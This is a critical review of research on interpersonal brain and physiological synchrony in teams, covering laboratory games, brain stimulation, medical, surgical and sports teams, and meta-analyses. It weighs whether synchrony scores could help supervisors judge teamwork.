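Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-brain amplitude correlation differentiates cooperation from competition in a motion-sensing sports game*, found a difference between cooperation and competition with only one of their two measures. They recorded EEG from 30 pairs of men playing doubles in a tennis video game with motion-sensing controllers, and analysed the 26 pairs with complete recordings. In the cooperative session, the two men played together against two computer-controlled opponents. In the competitive session, they played on opposite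 sides, each with a computer-controlled partner. This is a better comparison than one between a joint task and rest, because both sessions involve similar movements and about the same amount of interaction.

For each second of play, the researchers calculated the phase locking value and the amplitude correlation, which measures whether two people's brain rhythms grow stronger and weaker together. Amplitude correlation was higher during cooperation in the theta, alpha and beta bands, but phase locking did not differ significantly in any band. Liu and colleagues suggest that phase locking may matter more in tasks that need exact timing, such as playing the guitar together, than in tennis, where partners make different movements. The one-second windows may also have hidden a real difference, since short windows inflate phase-based scores.

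The players' visual input may explain part of the amplitude result. In the competitive matches, each half of the screen showed one player's view. If the men shared a single view when they cooperated, they received more similar input. The alpha and beta differences were over the visual areas at the back of the head, and Liu and colleagues suggest that similar visual processing could account for them.

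Other experiments differ on whether synchrony is higher during cooperation or competition. In *Brain-to-Brain Coupling in the Gamma-Band as a Marker of Shared Intentionality*, theta coupling was slightly higher in competition. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the neural mechanisms underlying cooperation and competition behavior*, recorded from electrodes inside the brain and found that gamma synchrony was higher during competition in the insula but higher during cooperation in the inferior frontal gyrus. A supervisor therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether two people are working together or against each other.

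### Watching a cartoon, playing Jenga and talking

People can also score highly on synchrony measures without interacting. *Interpersonal neural synchrony across levels of interpersonal closeness and social interactivity* reports a 2025 experiment in which Carollo, Bizzego and colleagues used fNIRS to record 284 people: 70 pairs of close friends, 39 romantic couples, and 33 mothers with their five-year-old children. Each pair watched a cartoon without interacting, played the block-stacking game Jenga cooperatively, and talked freely, in random order.

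Overall, synchrony was highest during the cartoon, lower during Jenga and lowest during conversation, the opposite of the order the researchers expected. The differences were very small. Synchrony during the cartoon was 0.03 standard deviations higher than during Jenga and 0.17 higher than during conversation. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant, because the analysis used more than 71,000 scores from individual pairs of sensors. In two of the ten combinations of brain regions, synchrony was instead highest during Jenga, so the overall average may hide some effect of active cooperation.

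The events in the cartoon probably contributed to its high score. Carollo and colleagues compared real pairs with pseudo-pairs who had done the same task, and the real pairs scored higher. But they pooled all three tasks for this comparison, then ranked the tasks using only the real pairs. Pseudo-pairs from the cartoon would have seen the same events at the same times, while pseudo-pairs from two different conversations would have shared almost nothing. Subtracting each task's pseudo-pair score from its real-pair score might have changed the ranking.

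The researchers also expected mothers and children to be the most synchronised, followed by couples and then friends. Instead, mothers and children were the least synchronised, and couples and friends did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that closeness reduces synchrony, because the children's brains were still developing and the researchers used one device for the mothers and children in Vienna and another for the adults in Trento. Carollo and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found more inter-brain synchrony in couples than in strangers, but also one that found less synchrony in bodily signals between people who were closer. A supervisor therefore could not use the score to judge how close team members are.

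### Whether synchrony predicts how well a team does

Although synchrony did not distinguish teams from individuals, Reinero and colleagues found that it predicted performance among the teams but not among the individuals. For each standard deviation of extra synchrony, teams did 0.20 standard deviations better relative to the individuals. Identification with the group, generosity in the money-sharing game and skill at recognising emotions in photographs of eyes did not predict performance. The link with synchrony remained when the researchers added these measures to the analysis.

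This is some of the better evidence for incremental validity, but the comparison gave synchrony an advantage. The researchers asked about identification only once, after the session, but had a separate synchrony score for each task, so only synchrony could reflect changes from one task to the next. They also had every team's chat messages, which a supervisor could read without putting a headset on anyone. They noticed that some teams had more structure and leadership than others, but did not test whether the messages predicted performance.

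The analysis also mixed differences between teams with differences between tasks. Teams generally beat individuals, but they did much worse at typing because they had to coordinate their edits. If synchrony was also low during typing, it would correlate with performance even if better teams were no more synchronised than worse ones. Reinero and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis without typing. The effect shrank by about a quarter but was still significant. Its size varied between the remaining tasks, and they call for replication.

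In the card game, groups had a synchrony score of 0.191 in successful rounds and 0.177 in failed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 10 of the 45 rounds in this comparison were successful, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In half of the rounds, Kennedy and colleagues also secretly asked one player to act as a saboteur by occasionally laying a wrong card while behaving naturally. The other players generally did not suspect anything, but synchrony was lower in these rounds (0.166 compared with 0.189, p = 0.013). A supervisor would want a signal that reveals a problem before the team notices it.

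The evidence for such a signal is weak, though. The test compared 18 rounds with a saboteur and 27 without, and treated them as independent even though they came from at most ten groups. The saboteur also had a different task from the others, having to decide when to cheat and how to hide it. This alone could lower the group's synchrony score without any change in how the other two players coordinated. Measuring synchrony between only the two honest players would help separate these explanations. It would also be the relevant comparison for a team with a faulty AI, since the AI has no brain signal that could lower the score.

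Training should improve teamwork, so it provides another test of synchrony as a measure. In *Neuroergonomics evaluation of teamwork in a fast-paced communication and shared decision-making task*, researchers randomly assigned 24 pairs to structured team training or no training, then recorded them with fNIRS in a simulation of fast-paced work. The trained pairs had lower synchrony at some sensors over the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decision-making, even though observers rated their teamwork higher.

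The researchers also used synchrony to predict which pairs had received training. The predictions were about 73% accurate, equivalent to 17 or 18 of the 24 pairs, while guessing would get about 12 right. With so few pairs, the margin of error is around 18 percentage points either way. The classifier did better when the researchers calibrated it against the observers' ratings, but a supervisor who calibrated it this way would still need observers.

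### Why recordings cannot settle the cause

Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the difference in synchrony, unless the difference arose by chance. Random assignment does not show that lower synchrony made the trained pairs work better. Training probably also changed how the pairs talked and divided the work, and either change could have affected both synchrony and the observers' ratings.

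Novembre and Iannetti distinguish two views of synchrony. In the first, synchrony is a mechanism of interaction, because the brain samples information in rhythmic pulses and two people whose rhythms line up might exchange information more easily. In the second, synchrony is a by-product of shared input or matched movement and has no effect on the interaction. Under either view, synchrony should accompany good coordination, so a correlation between the two does not show which view is right.

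Synchrony that precedes good performance does not necessarily cause it either. Novembre and Iannetti give the example of a barometer, which changes before a storm but does not cause it. Reinero and colleagues acknowledge that performance could also influence synchrony. For instance, members of a team that is doing well may become more absorbed in the task and so respond to it more similarly.

Researchers disagree about whether better statistics could solve the problem. In *Hyperscanning*, Markus and Shamay-Tsoory recommend methods such as Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another, as the driver-empath model does. Novembre and Iannetti reply to such proposals that statistics can only infer causes indirectly, and cannot separate rival explanations if the recordings lack the necessary information. For example, if a shared alarm reached one person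 first, that person could still appear to influence the other.

Markus and Shamay-Tsoory also propose giving pairs live feedback on their synchrony. Two people would watch an animated fish that swims faster as their synchrony rises, and try to speed it up. If they learned to do this and then cooperated better, that would suggest synchrony affects cooperation. But the benefit could also come from expecting to improve, or from whatever the pair did to speed up the fish, such as breathing in step.

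### Stimulating both partners

Novembre and Iannetti argue that researchers should impose synchrony on people and see whether their coordination changes. One way is to pass a weak alternating current through each partner's scalp. The two currents can rise and fall together (in phase) or in opposition (anti-phase). Each person gets the same kind of current in both conditions, so the main difference is the timing between the two brains.

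Novembre and Iannetti describe an experiment in which in-phase current at 20 cycles per second over the movement areas of both partners' brains helped pairs synchronize their finger taps more accurately. Gugnowska and colleagues report that the advantage over anti-phase current was clearest in the first taps after a silent planning period, when the partners had no sounds to follow. In another experiment, students learned more when they and their instructor both received in-phase current at six cycles per second.

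Stimulation experiments differ in what they can show:

| Comparison | What changes | What an effect on teamwork would show |
|---|---|---|
| One partner stimulated or neither | One person's brain activity, and perhaps synchrony | The stimulated region may matter; synchrony might matter too, if it also changed |
| Both partners stimulated or neither | Both people's brain activity, and perhaps synchrony | Either change could be responsible |
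| Both stimulated, in phase or anti-phase | Mainly the timing between the brains | Timing between brains can affect teamwork |
| Matching or mismatched rhythms of sound or light, ending before the task | Rhythms that persist in each brain for a while | Timing can affect teamwork without shared input during the task |

Two more recent experiments report that stimulation improved cooperation. *Sensory multi-brain stimulation enhances dyadic cooperative behavior* (2025) used sensory rhythms at 16 and 40 cycles per second and concludes that synchrony "causally drives cooperative success". Zheng and Lu (2025) draw a similar conclusion in *Non-invasive dual-brain stimulation facilitates social cooperation through enhancing interpersonal neural synchronization*. To support a causal claim, researchers have to rule out that stimulation simply made each person more alert or better at the task. Comparing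 in-phase with anti-phase stimulation does this better than comparing stimulation with no stimulation.

Even a well-controlled benefit from stimulation has limited implications for monitoring. An in-phase current drives both brains from outside, so it can show that aligned rhythms help people tap together, but not that brains normally align by influencing each other. Zamm and colleagues also note that electrical and magnetic stimulation has low spatial resolution, so researchers cannot be very specific about what they are changing. A benefit for tapping may not carry over to work in which people need to do different things at different times. Supervisors would still need evidence from the relevant task that naturally occurring synchrony is linked to performance.

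### Stimulating one partner during Tetris

S. H. Jessica Tan, S. P. Jessie Leuk and Wei-Peng Teo, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tried to change synchrony by stimulating only one person in each pair. They published the experiment in *NeuroImage*, and *Neuroscientists find a teamwork paradox* (Dolan, 2026) describes it. They recruited 33 same-gender pairs of strangers, who came to the laboratory three times to play Tetris, a video game in which players move and rotate falling blocks to complete rows.

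At each visit, the participants played both separately and together, for seven minutes. In the joint game, one person could only move the blocks left and right, and the other could only rotate them. They were not allowed to talk, so each had to anticipate what the other would do. The researchers used fNIRS to record activity in the prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people take another person's perspective.

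Before two of the three sessions, the researchers applied magnetic stimulation over the right temporoparietal junction of one randomly chosen partner. Before one, they used a continuous pattern of pulses that normally reduces activity there for a while, and before the other, an interrupted pattern that normally increases it. The remaining session, without stimulation, was the baseline.

Synchrony was higher when the pairs played together than when they played separately or rested, especially in the prefrontal cortex. Shared visual input may explain some of this difference. Neither pattern of stimulation changed synchrony or how well the pairs played.

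This null result is weak evidence about whether synchrony causes good teamwork. To test that, the researchers needed to change synchrony and measure whether performance also changed. Since synchrony stayed the same, we would not expect performance to change even if synchrony were essential to it. The result is more direct evidence against the narrower idea that briefly altering this one region in one partner has a large effect on cooperation.

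The stimulation may have had no detectable effect for several reasons. Tan, Leuk and Teo suggest that the other partner's brain may have adapted to maintain the connection. People also respond differently to this kind of stimulation, so the pulses may not have changed activity in some participants. The researchers also did not target the prefrontal cortex, where synchrony was stronger. With 33 pairs, an experiment that compares each pair with itself has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Dolan gives no estimates of the effects or their margins of error, which would show how large an effect the data can rule out.

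A stronger test would stimulate both partners, compare in-phase with anti-phase current, and record their brain activity to check that synchrony had changed. Novembre and Iannetti also recommend combining stimulation with hyperscanning.

### Synchrony as effort to follow a partner

Tan, Leuk and Teo also found that pairs with higher synchrony in the prefrontal cortex made fewer combination moves, in which several rows disappear at once. These moves need planning because players usually have to leave a gap and wait for the right block. Dolan reports as a possible explanation that synchrony might reflect the effort of working out a partner's strategy rather than success in carrying it out.

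Mutual prediction theory could explain this. If the person rotating the blocks does not know where the other intends to put them, both have to keep guessing what the other will do, which may make their prefrontal activity more similar. Once they have a shared plan, they can spend less effort predicting each other and more on the blocks. The researchers who studied team training explain their result in much the same way, and suggest that well-coordinated teams may need less coupling between members' brains. This could also explain why the more synchronised teams found fewer victims in the search-and-rescue exercise.

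Other results fit the effort explanation less well. The saboteur in the card game made play harder to predict, which should have required more effort, but synchrony fell. Carollo and colleagues describe free conversation as less predictable than Jenga, yet it produced less synchrony. Reinero and colleagues found that the more synchronised teams performed better. Effort may matter most when two people have to control the same thing quickly, as in Tetris, but nobody predicted that pattern before seeing the results.

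The Tetris result also has other possible explanations. The pairs played three sessions, so they may have made more combination moves as they learned the game while their synchrony fell for an unrelated reason. Some pairs may also have preferred to clear rows one at a time, which is safer and not necessarily a sign of bad teamwork. The researchers also counted completed rows, but Dolan describes a negative link only between synchrony and combination moves.

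Researchers could test the effort explanation by letting pairs practise until they play well, then giving each person a new, equally skilled partner. The game and the screen would stay the same, but each player would have to learn how the new partner plays. If the explanation is right, both synchrony and a separate measure of effort, such as pupil size, should rise after the switch and then gradually fall.

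If the explanation is right, a supervisor should treat high synchrony as a possible warning that team members are struggling to follow each other. Low synchrony would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the team coordinates easily or that its members have stopped paying attention to each other.

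## Studies in medical training, sport and other working teams

Most laboratory participants sit still, and in several experiments they were not allowed to talk. People in working teams walk around, talk over each other and have different jobs, so studies of these teams can show whether the sensors and the link between synchrony and good teamwork hold up outside the laboratory. The researchers mostly recorded training sessions, operations and sports practices, and did not randomly assign teams to anything that would improve or harm their teamwork. Their results can therefore show that synchrony and teamwork are correlated, but not that one affects the other.

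### Ambulance teams at a simulated bus crash

The largest study, *Physiological team dynamics explored*, recorded 214 medical first responders in 60 teams of three or four, at training sites in five European cities. They walked around a ten-by-ten-metre space wearing mixed-reality headsets that showed a simulated bus crash with 21 casualties. Each team had eight or nine minutes to share out roles, call for support and sort the casualties by urgency. Every team did one crash on a street and one in a tunnel, in random order.

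The researchers used chest electrodes to measure heart rate and two kinds of heart rate variability. RMSSD is based on the differences between successive gaps between heartbeats, and SDNN is the standard deviation of all the gaps. They measured the synchrony of each pair of team members with dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of the two signals until they match as closely as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. A smaller total means higher synchrony. For example, heart rates of 70, 72, 75, 75 and 70, 70, 72, 75 differ by a total of 5 beats when compared step by step, but dynamic time warping gives a difference of zero because the second person's heart rate follows the same course one step later.

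Heart rate synchrony was higher while teams sorted casualties than while they stood still looking at a cross or during a two-minute period when they could move around but had no task. SDNN synchrony also rose at some stages, but RMSSD synchrony was lower during the emergencies than when standing still. A trainer could therefore see synchrony rise on one measure and fall on another, even though both are calculated from the same heartbeats.

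The researchers point out that a faster heartbeat is less variable, which brings people's measurements closer together and automatically raises synchrony. This might explain the SDNN result, but it should also have raised RMSSD synchrony, which fell.

On all three measures, pairs were more synchronised when they were closer together. The researchers treat distance as a rough guide to collaboration, but acknowledge that two people can work separately while standing back to back. People who are close together also tend to see the same casualty, hear the same shouts and crouch at the same time. Comparing real pairs with pseudo-pairs from different teams who were equally far apart would help show how much of the synchrony came from working together.

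The researchers recommend calculating synchrony every five seconds. At that interval, synchrony differed between the street and the tunnel, but at 60 seconds the difference disappeared. However, each heart rate value was already an average over 30 seconds, and each variability value covered 90 seconds, so neighbouring five-second scores came largely from the same heartbeats. The shorter interval also increased the number of observations from 3,543 to 43,248 without adding any teams, which makes it easier for a small difference to reach significance.

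The study did not compare synchrony with observers' ratings or with how well the teams sorted the casualties, so a trainer cannot conclude from it that a more synchronised team is doing better. It does show that heart signals can be recorded from moving teams and that synchrony changes with the situation. The researchers say that comparing synchrony with a standard teamwork rating scale is an essential next step.

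### Comparisons with ratings of medical teams

Patino Melo, Wallot and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological synchrony amongst medical residents during crisis management simulation training*, compared teams' skin conductance with ratings of their leaders. They recorded 29 medical residents in nine teams during simulated emergencies lasting 10 to 20 minutes, and scored each team's skin conductance with recurrence analysis. Two emergency physicians watched the videos and rated only the team leaders, on leadership and communication.

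Teams with higher recurrence during the simulation tended to have better-rated leaders (Kendall's tau = 0.535, p = 0.046). The nine teams form 36 pairs, and the team with higher recurrence had the better-rated leader in about 27 of them, compared with 18 expected by chance. The researchers also tested recurrence in the three minutes before the simulation and found no significant link. Correcting for these two tests would make the main result non-significant too. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had a 34% chance of detecting a correlation this strong.

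It is also unclear whether recurrence reflected synchrony at all. The recurrence rate was 6.7% during the simulations and 0.7% in artificial data, but the researchers made the artificial data by shuffling each person's individual readings, which is too easy a baseline to beat when a signal changes gradually. They could not use pseudo-teams because the recordings differed in length. Recurrence was slightly higher (7.2%) before the simulation, when residents were receiving instructions, filling in a questionnaire or chatting.

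Patino Melo and colleagues suggest three explanations for the link between synchrony and leadership. A good leader may align the team's emotions, a team whose emotions are already aligned may be easier to lead, or the difficulty of the case may affect both. The last explanation is hard to dismiss because the teams faced different emergencies, from a child who had nearly drowned to a trauma patient thrown from a horse. To test the effect of leadership, researchers could train a randomly chosen half of the leaders, give every team the same case, and check whether synchrony differs.

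*Linking physiological coordination and behavioral pattern complexity to team adaptation and performance* (Hałgas, Westerink and colleagues, 2026) covers larger teams of practising staff. The researchers recorded 20 teams of six to ten members, 150 people in total, at two Dutch hospitals. Trainers rated each team's performance, and the members rated how well their team had adapted to unexpected events.

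The researchers also examined what the teams were doing while their signals were synchronised. Coders labelled the videos second by second for types of coordination, such as giving an instruction or helping without being asked. A computer program then searched for patterns, which were sequences that recurred at least three times with more regular timing than chance would produce. A question followed by an answer is a simple pattern. A complex pattern contains smaller ones, such as two rounds of questions and answers that lead to a decision.

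Neither heart rate synchrony nor skin conductance synchrony was related to the trainers' ratings or, overall, to the members' ratings of adaptation. But teams that reported adapting better had higher heart rate synchrony during simple patterns and lower skin conductance synchrony during complex ones. Hałgas and colleagues suggest that shared routines may produce synchrony in simple exchanges, though they call this explanation speculative. They also suggest that a team may temporarily lose synchrony when it has to find a new approach.

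On a separate measure, the skin conductance of teams that trainers rated better repeated sequences of states more regularly, but only during complex patterns. This result (p = 0.008) would narrowly miss significance if corrected for the eight combinations of signal measure and outcome that the researchers tested. The two results for adaptation would remain significant. However, the analyses used 496 patterns from only 19 teams and did not allow the effect of complexity to differ between teams, so they probably overstate the certainty of all three results. The models' main variables explained only about 3% to 7% of the variation in the physiological measures.

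The same study shows how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. At first, the complexity of a team's patterns seemed to explain 40% of the variation in trainers' ratings, but the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for which hospital the team came from. The hospitals differed in their staff, scenarios and training, and possibly in how strictly the trainers marked. The study could not separate these influences. A supervisor comparing synchrony across two sites could likewise mistake differences between the sites for differences in how well the teams work.

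Viriyopase and Narajeenron (2025), in *Correlation Between Electroencephalogram Brain-to-Brain Synchronization and Team Strategies and Tools*, found a much stronger but negative relationship. They recorded EEG from 15 groups of six students in Thailand as each group treated a virtual patient with COVID-19 pneumonia in two 30-minute sessions. The students sat at computers in the same room, spoke through microphones and played different professions, such as doctor, pharmacist and nurse. Trained raters rated the teams using TeamSTEPPS, a standard framework covering team structure, communication, leadership, situation monitoring and mutual support.

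Groups with higher alpha synchrony over the front of the head had lower ratings in all five areas, with correlations from −0.80 to −0.93. Individuals' synchrony was not significantly related to their own ratings, so a trainer could not use these results to assess one student. The researchers had predicted only that the correlations would probably not be strongly positive, because the students could not see each other's faces. A correlation near zero would also have fitted that prediction.

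How much the students talked might explain part of the result. Viriyopase and Narajeenron calculated synchrony only from periods when team members were speaking, so a group that spoke less would provide less EEG data, and would probably also get a lower communication rating. In the card game experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, shorter recordings gave higher synchrony scores. Viriyopase and Narajeenron normalised their scores, which may have reduced the effect of recording length, but comparing equal amounts of speech from every group would be a clearer test.

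The result also conflicts with the laboratory study by Reinero and colleagues, who used the same type of synchrony score and found that more synchronised teams performed better. Their teams typed messages and worked on puzzles without fixed roles, so the difference in results could come from how members communicated or how they divided the work.

### Surgical teams in real operations

For *Mutual information-based teamwork evaluation in real-world environments*, Ronca, Castagneto Gissey and colleagues (2025) recorded eight four-person teams during real hernia operations in Rome. Experienced surgeons led four teams and trainees led the other four. The researchers used EEG to estimate each person's mental workload and emotional engagement every second, then calculated how much information these estimates shared across the team in 90-second windows.

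They compared the real teams with artificial teams of people from different operations, using recordings from the same point in the procedure. The artificial teams scored close to zero, and the real teams scored significantly higher. Like other pseudo-pair comparisons, this does not rule out the effect of events that only one team experienced, such as unexpected bleeding.

Teams with higher EEG scores did better on a combined measure of operating time, materials used and patient comfort (correlation 0.63). The scores also correlated at 0.69 with an expert observer's assessment, but that assessment combined ratings of workload and emotion and did not directly rate teamwork. Because the EEG score was also built from estimates of workload and emotion, the second correlation may show only that EEG tracks these two states.

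The expert teams scored 0.89 standard deviations higher than the trainee teams, and Ronca and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02. An ordinary *t*-test comparing four teams with four others gives a p-value of about 0.25 for a difference that size. The reported value therefore seems to depend on treating repeated measurements from the same teams as independent. The study also needs replication by other researchers, because at least one of the researchers is affiliated with BrainSigns, the company that makes the headset.

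### One volleyball team over nine practices

A study of a single team can follow how synchrony changes from day to day. In *Syncing to perform?*, Tamminen, Danyluck and colleagues (2023) followed a men's volleyball team over nine practices. According to *Syncing to perform*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, the team had 16 university players and the study lasted two months. Before each practice, the coach led the players in a group visualisation while chest harnesses recorded their heartbeats. After practice, the players rated how emotionally in tune they had felt, and the players and coach rated performance.

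Physiological synchrony before practice was associated with the coach's ratings, while the players' feeling of being in tune was associated with their own ratings. The two kinds of synchrony were not significantly correlated. This suggests that heart signals might provide information that a questionnaire about emotional connection does not. However, the conference abstract reports that the players' feeling of being in tune predicted the coach's ratings, while the journal article reports no such link, so the conclusion may depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

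Following one team keeps the players, coach and routine the same in every comparison. The synchrony also came before the performance, so shared movement during play could not have caused the synchrony. But with only nine practices, a correlation between daily team scores has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Performance ratings were also higher later in the season, so anything else that changed as the players gained experience could appear to be linked to performance.

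The result may not apply to other teams. Gordon and colleagues describe an earlier study that followed one group of four students through 18 meetings over six months. When the students' heart rate variability was more synchronized, ratings of their teamwork and productivity were lower. A supervisor might need to compare synchrony with ratings for each team before using it, and again if the members or the task changed.

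### Sensors and lost data in working conditions

The chest electrodes in the bus-crash study took about three minutes per person to attach, and technical problems spoiled 6 of 214 heart recordings. This low failure rate matters more for larger teams if the analysis needs data from everyone. If recordings fail independently at this rate, about 11% of four-person teams and 20% of eight-person teams will be missing at least one recording.

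| Study | Teams analysed | Sensors | Lost or altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physiological team dynamics explored* | 60 | Chest electrodes | 6 of 214 heart recordings lost; position data missing for 14 of 120 scenarios |
| Patino Melo and colleagues | 9 | Wristbands | Artefacts removed by hand; amount not tracked |
| Hałgas and colleagues | 19 of 20 | Wristbands | 6 of 43 scenarios dropped for data quality, and 2 more because they had no recurring patterns |
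| Viriyopase and Narajeenron | 15 | EEG caps | 5 of 90 students excluded on health criteria; contact quality varied widely between electrodes |
| Ronca and colleagues | 8 | EEG headsets with 8 electrodes | Noisy seconds removed and filled in from neighbouring ones |
| Tamminen and colleagues | 1 | Chest harnesses | Synchrony taken from the exercise before practice, not from play |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 pairs | Wristbands | Pairs sat at a shared computer, which limited movement |

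Wristbands are easier to wear than chest electrodes, but movement disrupts their readings more. Hałgas and colleagues had such noisy data that they averaged heart rate over 120 seconds. They calculated synchrony over the 60 seconds after each pattern began. The score for a 30-second exchange therefore used three minutes of heartbeats, most of which came from before or after the exchange. A trainer could not use such a score to identify which exchange had gone wrong.

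Patino Melo and colleagues did not ask residents to keep their wrists still, because this would have interfered with tasks such as chest compressions. Their data were probably worst during the most physical parts of an emergency, which may also be when teamwork matters most. Removing the artefacts could leave a score that mainly describes the calmer parts of the work.

### Why a peak needs context

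Huang and colleagues' study of medical pairs shows why a supervisor also needs to know what the team is saying. Four pairs of medical residents used BioWorld, a tutoring system in which learners pick out symptoms, order tests and rank possible diagnoses. Each pair shared one computer and talked through the case. The researchers compared heart rate synchrony with transcripts of the conversations and interviewed the residents afterwards.

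In the three pairs that reached the correct diagnosis, synchrony peaked when they found important test data, narrowed down the possible diagnoses or confirmed that a result fitted their explanation. The fourth pair failed, and their synchrony peaked while they went over the same symptoms and could not explain them. During one peak, a resident suggested that the patient's blood pressure was not "being appropriately managed... But of what?" One member of this pair later recalled that "we both reached like a limit in our knowledge".

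An alert set to go off at every peak would have gone off at all of these moments. A hint from a tutor each time might have helped the failing pair but interrupted the others just as they were making progress. The tutor could tell the situations apart only by listening to the conversation.

The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the residents' statements were in meaning. What the residents said during peaks in synchrony differed from the rest of the conversation, but average synchrony over a stretch of dialogue showed no reliable difference. Of 66 tests, 11 remained significant after correction, and all 11 used the peak value. However, synchrony did not differ significantly between types of teamwork, such as carrying out a task or giving emotional support. It may therefore help to find unusual moments without showing what type of teamwork they involve.

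Even this use is uncertain because there were only four pairs, one of which failed. If that pair was confused for most of the session, moments chosen at random would also have shown confusion. The evidence would be more convincing if people who did not know which pairs had succeeded compared the peaks with randomly chosen moments.

A fall in synchrony can be just as ambiguous. In one team from the bus-crash study, synchrony in heart rate and SDNN dropped sharply when the instructor announced a danger. The members may have become confused, or each may have turned to a different job, as a well-organised team should. The researchers knew about the announcement from video.

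If a supervisor has to listen to the conversation or watch the video anyway, measuring synchrony is useful only if it helps them find moments they would otherwise miss. It might be most useful in a debriefing, when a trainer has time to review only a few minutes of a long recording. Researchers could test this by showing trainers unlabeled clips, some from synchrony peaks and some from random moments, and asking which they would discuss with the team.

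## Pooled results and replication

Most studies so far have recorded too few teams to support firm conclusions on their own. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, so it can make up for small samples and show how much the results vary. It cannot correct a flaw that the studies share, such as partners reacting to the same screen, or recover results that nobody published.

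### Cooperation and inter-brain synchrony

Czeszumski, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Behavior Evokes Interbrain Synchrony in the Prefrontal and Temporoparietal Cortex*, pooled 13 fNIRS experiments with about 890 people, 847 of whom provided usable data. The tasks included Jenga, singing, drawing, tapping in time and solving everyday problems. Synchrony was 1.98 standard deviations higher during cooperation than in the comparison conditions (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.49). That is a very large effect, roughly the size of the height difference between men and women.

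The individual results varied widely. I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond sampling error, was 98.6%. The estimated variance of the true effects was 1.29, which implies that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.5 to 4.4. One reason is that the experiments made different comparisons. Some compared cooperation with competition, some compared cooperation with working alone, and one compared lovers with strangers.

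Selective reporting probably inflated the average. For each brain region that an original article reported, Czeszumski and colleagues used only the most central sensor. They acknowledge that published studies tend to report only significant comparisons, so the pooled figure mostly describes places on the head where synchrony had already appeared. If cooperation had no effect and a study of 30 pairs reported only the best of 22 independent sensors, the reported effect would still average about 0.35 standard deviations. This is far below the pooled 1.98, so such selection can't explain the whole result, but it could make a small effect look moderate.

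The researchers tested for missing studies in two ways. They first used Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies with weak results stayed unpublished, and found strong evidence of this pattern (p < 0.001). They then used the trim-and-fill method, which estimates the missing results and adds them back, and the average did not change. Neither test is decisive, because large standardised effects automatically have larger margins of error, which can produce the pattern without any bias, and trim-and-fill is unreliable when studies differ this much.

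All 13 experiments found significant synchrony in the prefrontal cortex. Czeszumski and colleagues call this consistency remarkable, given how different the tasks were, and conclude that the region has a general role in cooperation. But the prefrontal cortex is large, and the experiments found synchrony in different parts of it. It is also a little suspicious that every experiment succeeded. If each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all 13 would succeed only about 5% of the time. Either the effects are large enough to detect easily, or some unsuccessful experiments are missing.

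### Links with team inputs, processes and outputs

A later meta-analysis used the input-process-output model and covered more methods of recording brain activity. The researchers preregistered their plan, considered 229 studies and kept 41, with 1,326 teams in total. They pooled the results for inputs, processes and outputs separately, and each had a statistically significant positive association with inter-brain synchrony.

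*Trajectories of interbrain synchrony during teamwork* (Réveillé, Vergotte and colleagues, 2025) summarises this as evidence that team composition affects synchrony, that synchrony accompanies conditions such as feeling cooperative, and that it "in turn influences" performance. The last claim is too strong if the original studies only correlated synchrony with performance, because pooling correlations does not show which influences the other.

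Registering the plan limited the researchers' choices in pooling the data but had no effect on the analysts' choices in the original 41 studies.

Small samples make those choices more harmful. The 41 studies averaged about 32 teams each. In a study of 32 teams, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. So if the true correlation is 0.2, every study that finds a significant positive result will overestimate it. If journals publish these studies more readily than others, the average published correlation will also be too high, however many studies a meta-analysis includes.

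### Whether brain, body and behaviour agree

If synchrony in brain signals, heartbeats, sweating or movements always measures the same underlying thing, pairs who score highly on one kind should usually score highly on the others.

Ohayon and Gordon (2025), in *Multimodal interpersonal synchrony*, pooled studies that measured at least two kinds of synchrony in the same pairs:

| Kinds of synchrony | Samples | People | Correlation (95% interval) |
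|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and behaviour | 37 | 1,342 | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.41) |
| Autonomic signals and behaviour | 13 | 369 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.30) |
| Brain and autonomic signals | 3 | 150 | Not pooled; results inconsistent |

These correlations are positive but weak. Out of 100 pairs with above-average brain synchrony, about 60 would also have above-average behavioural synchrony, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The figure for autonomic synchrony is about 56.

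The agreement between brain and behaviour was higher when researchers calculated both over windows of the same length, so its size depends partly on the analysis. Some of it may also come from matched movement.

Unreliable measurement could make the correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each score were noise, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of 0.36. To make this correction, researchers would have to measure how reliable the scores are by recording the same pairs more than once under the same conditions.

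In *Multimodal hyperscanning reveals that synchrony of body and mind are distinct*, Reindl, Wass and colleagues (2022) recorded brain and heart signals at the same time. Each of 34 girls aged 10 to 18 played a computer game with her mother and with a woman she did not know. In the cooperative version, the two players tried to press a key at the same moment when a ball appeared. In the competitive version, each tried to press first. They could not talk, and a towel covered their hands. For comparison, each pair also watched a relaxing underwater video.

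Brain synchrony was higher with the mother than with the stranger, but heart synchrony was not. Brain and heart synchrony were positively related during competition but not during cooperation. Reindl and colleagues conclude that the two measures may reflect distinct processes, and that shared arousal alone is unlikely to explain the higher brain synchrony with mothers. Age is another possible explanation for that difference, because the mothers averaged 45 years and the strangers 23.

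The brain measure may also have included some bodily activity. Reindl and colleagues analysed frequencies from 0.08 to 0.5 Hz, which excludes the heartbeat but includes breathing and slow waves in blood pressure. This could help explain why brain and heart synchrony were related during competition, but it cannot easily explain why they diverged during cooperation, since bodily activity in the brain signal should have made them more alike.

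Gordon, Wallot and Berson (2021) found that synchrony in heart rate and synchrony in skin conductance, though both are autonomic signals, had opposite effects on how group members displayed emotion. A score that averaged the two signals could have hidden both effects.

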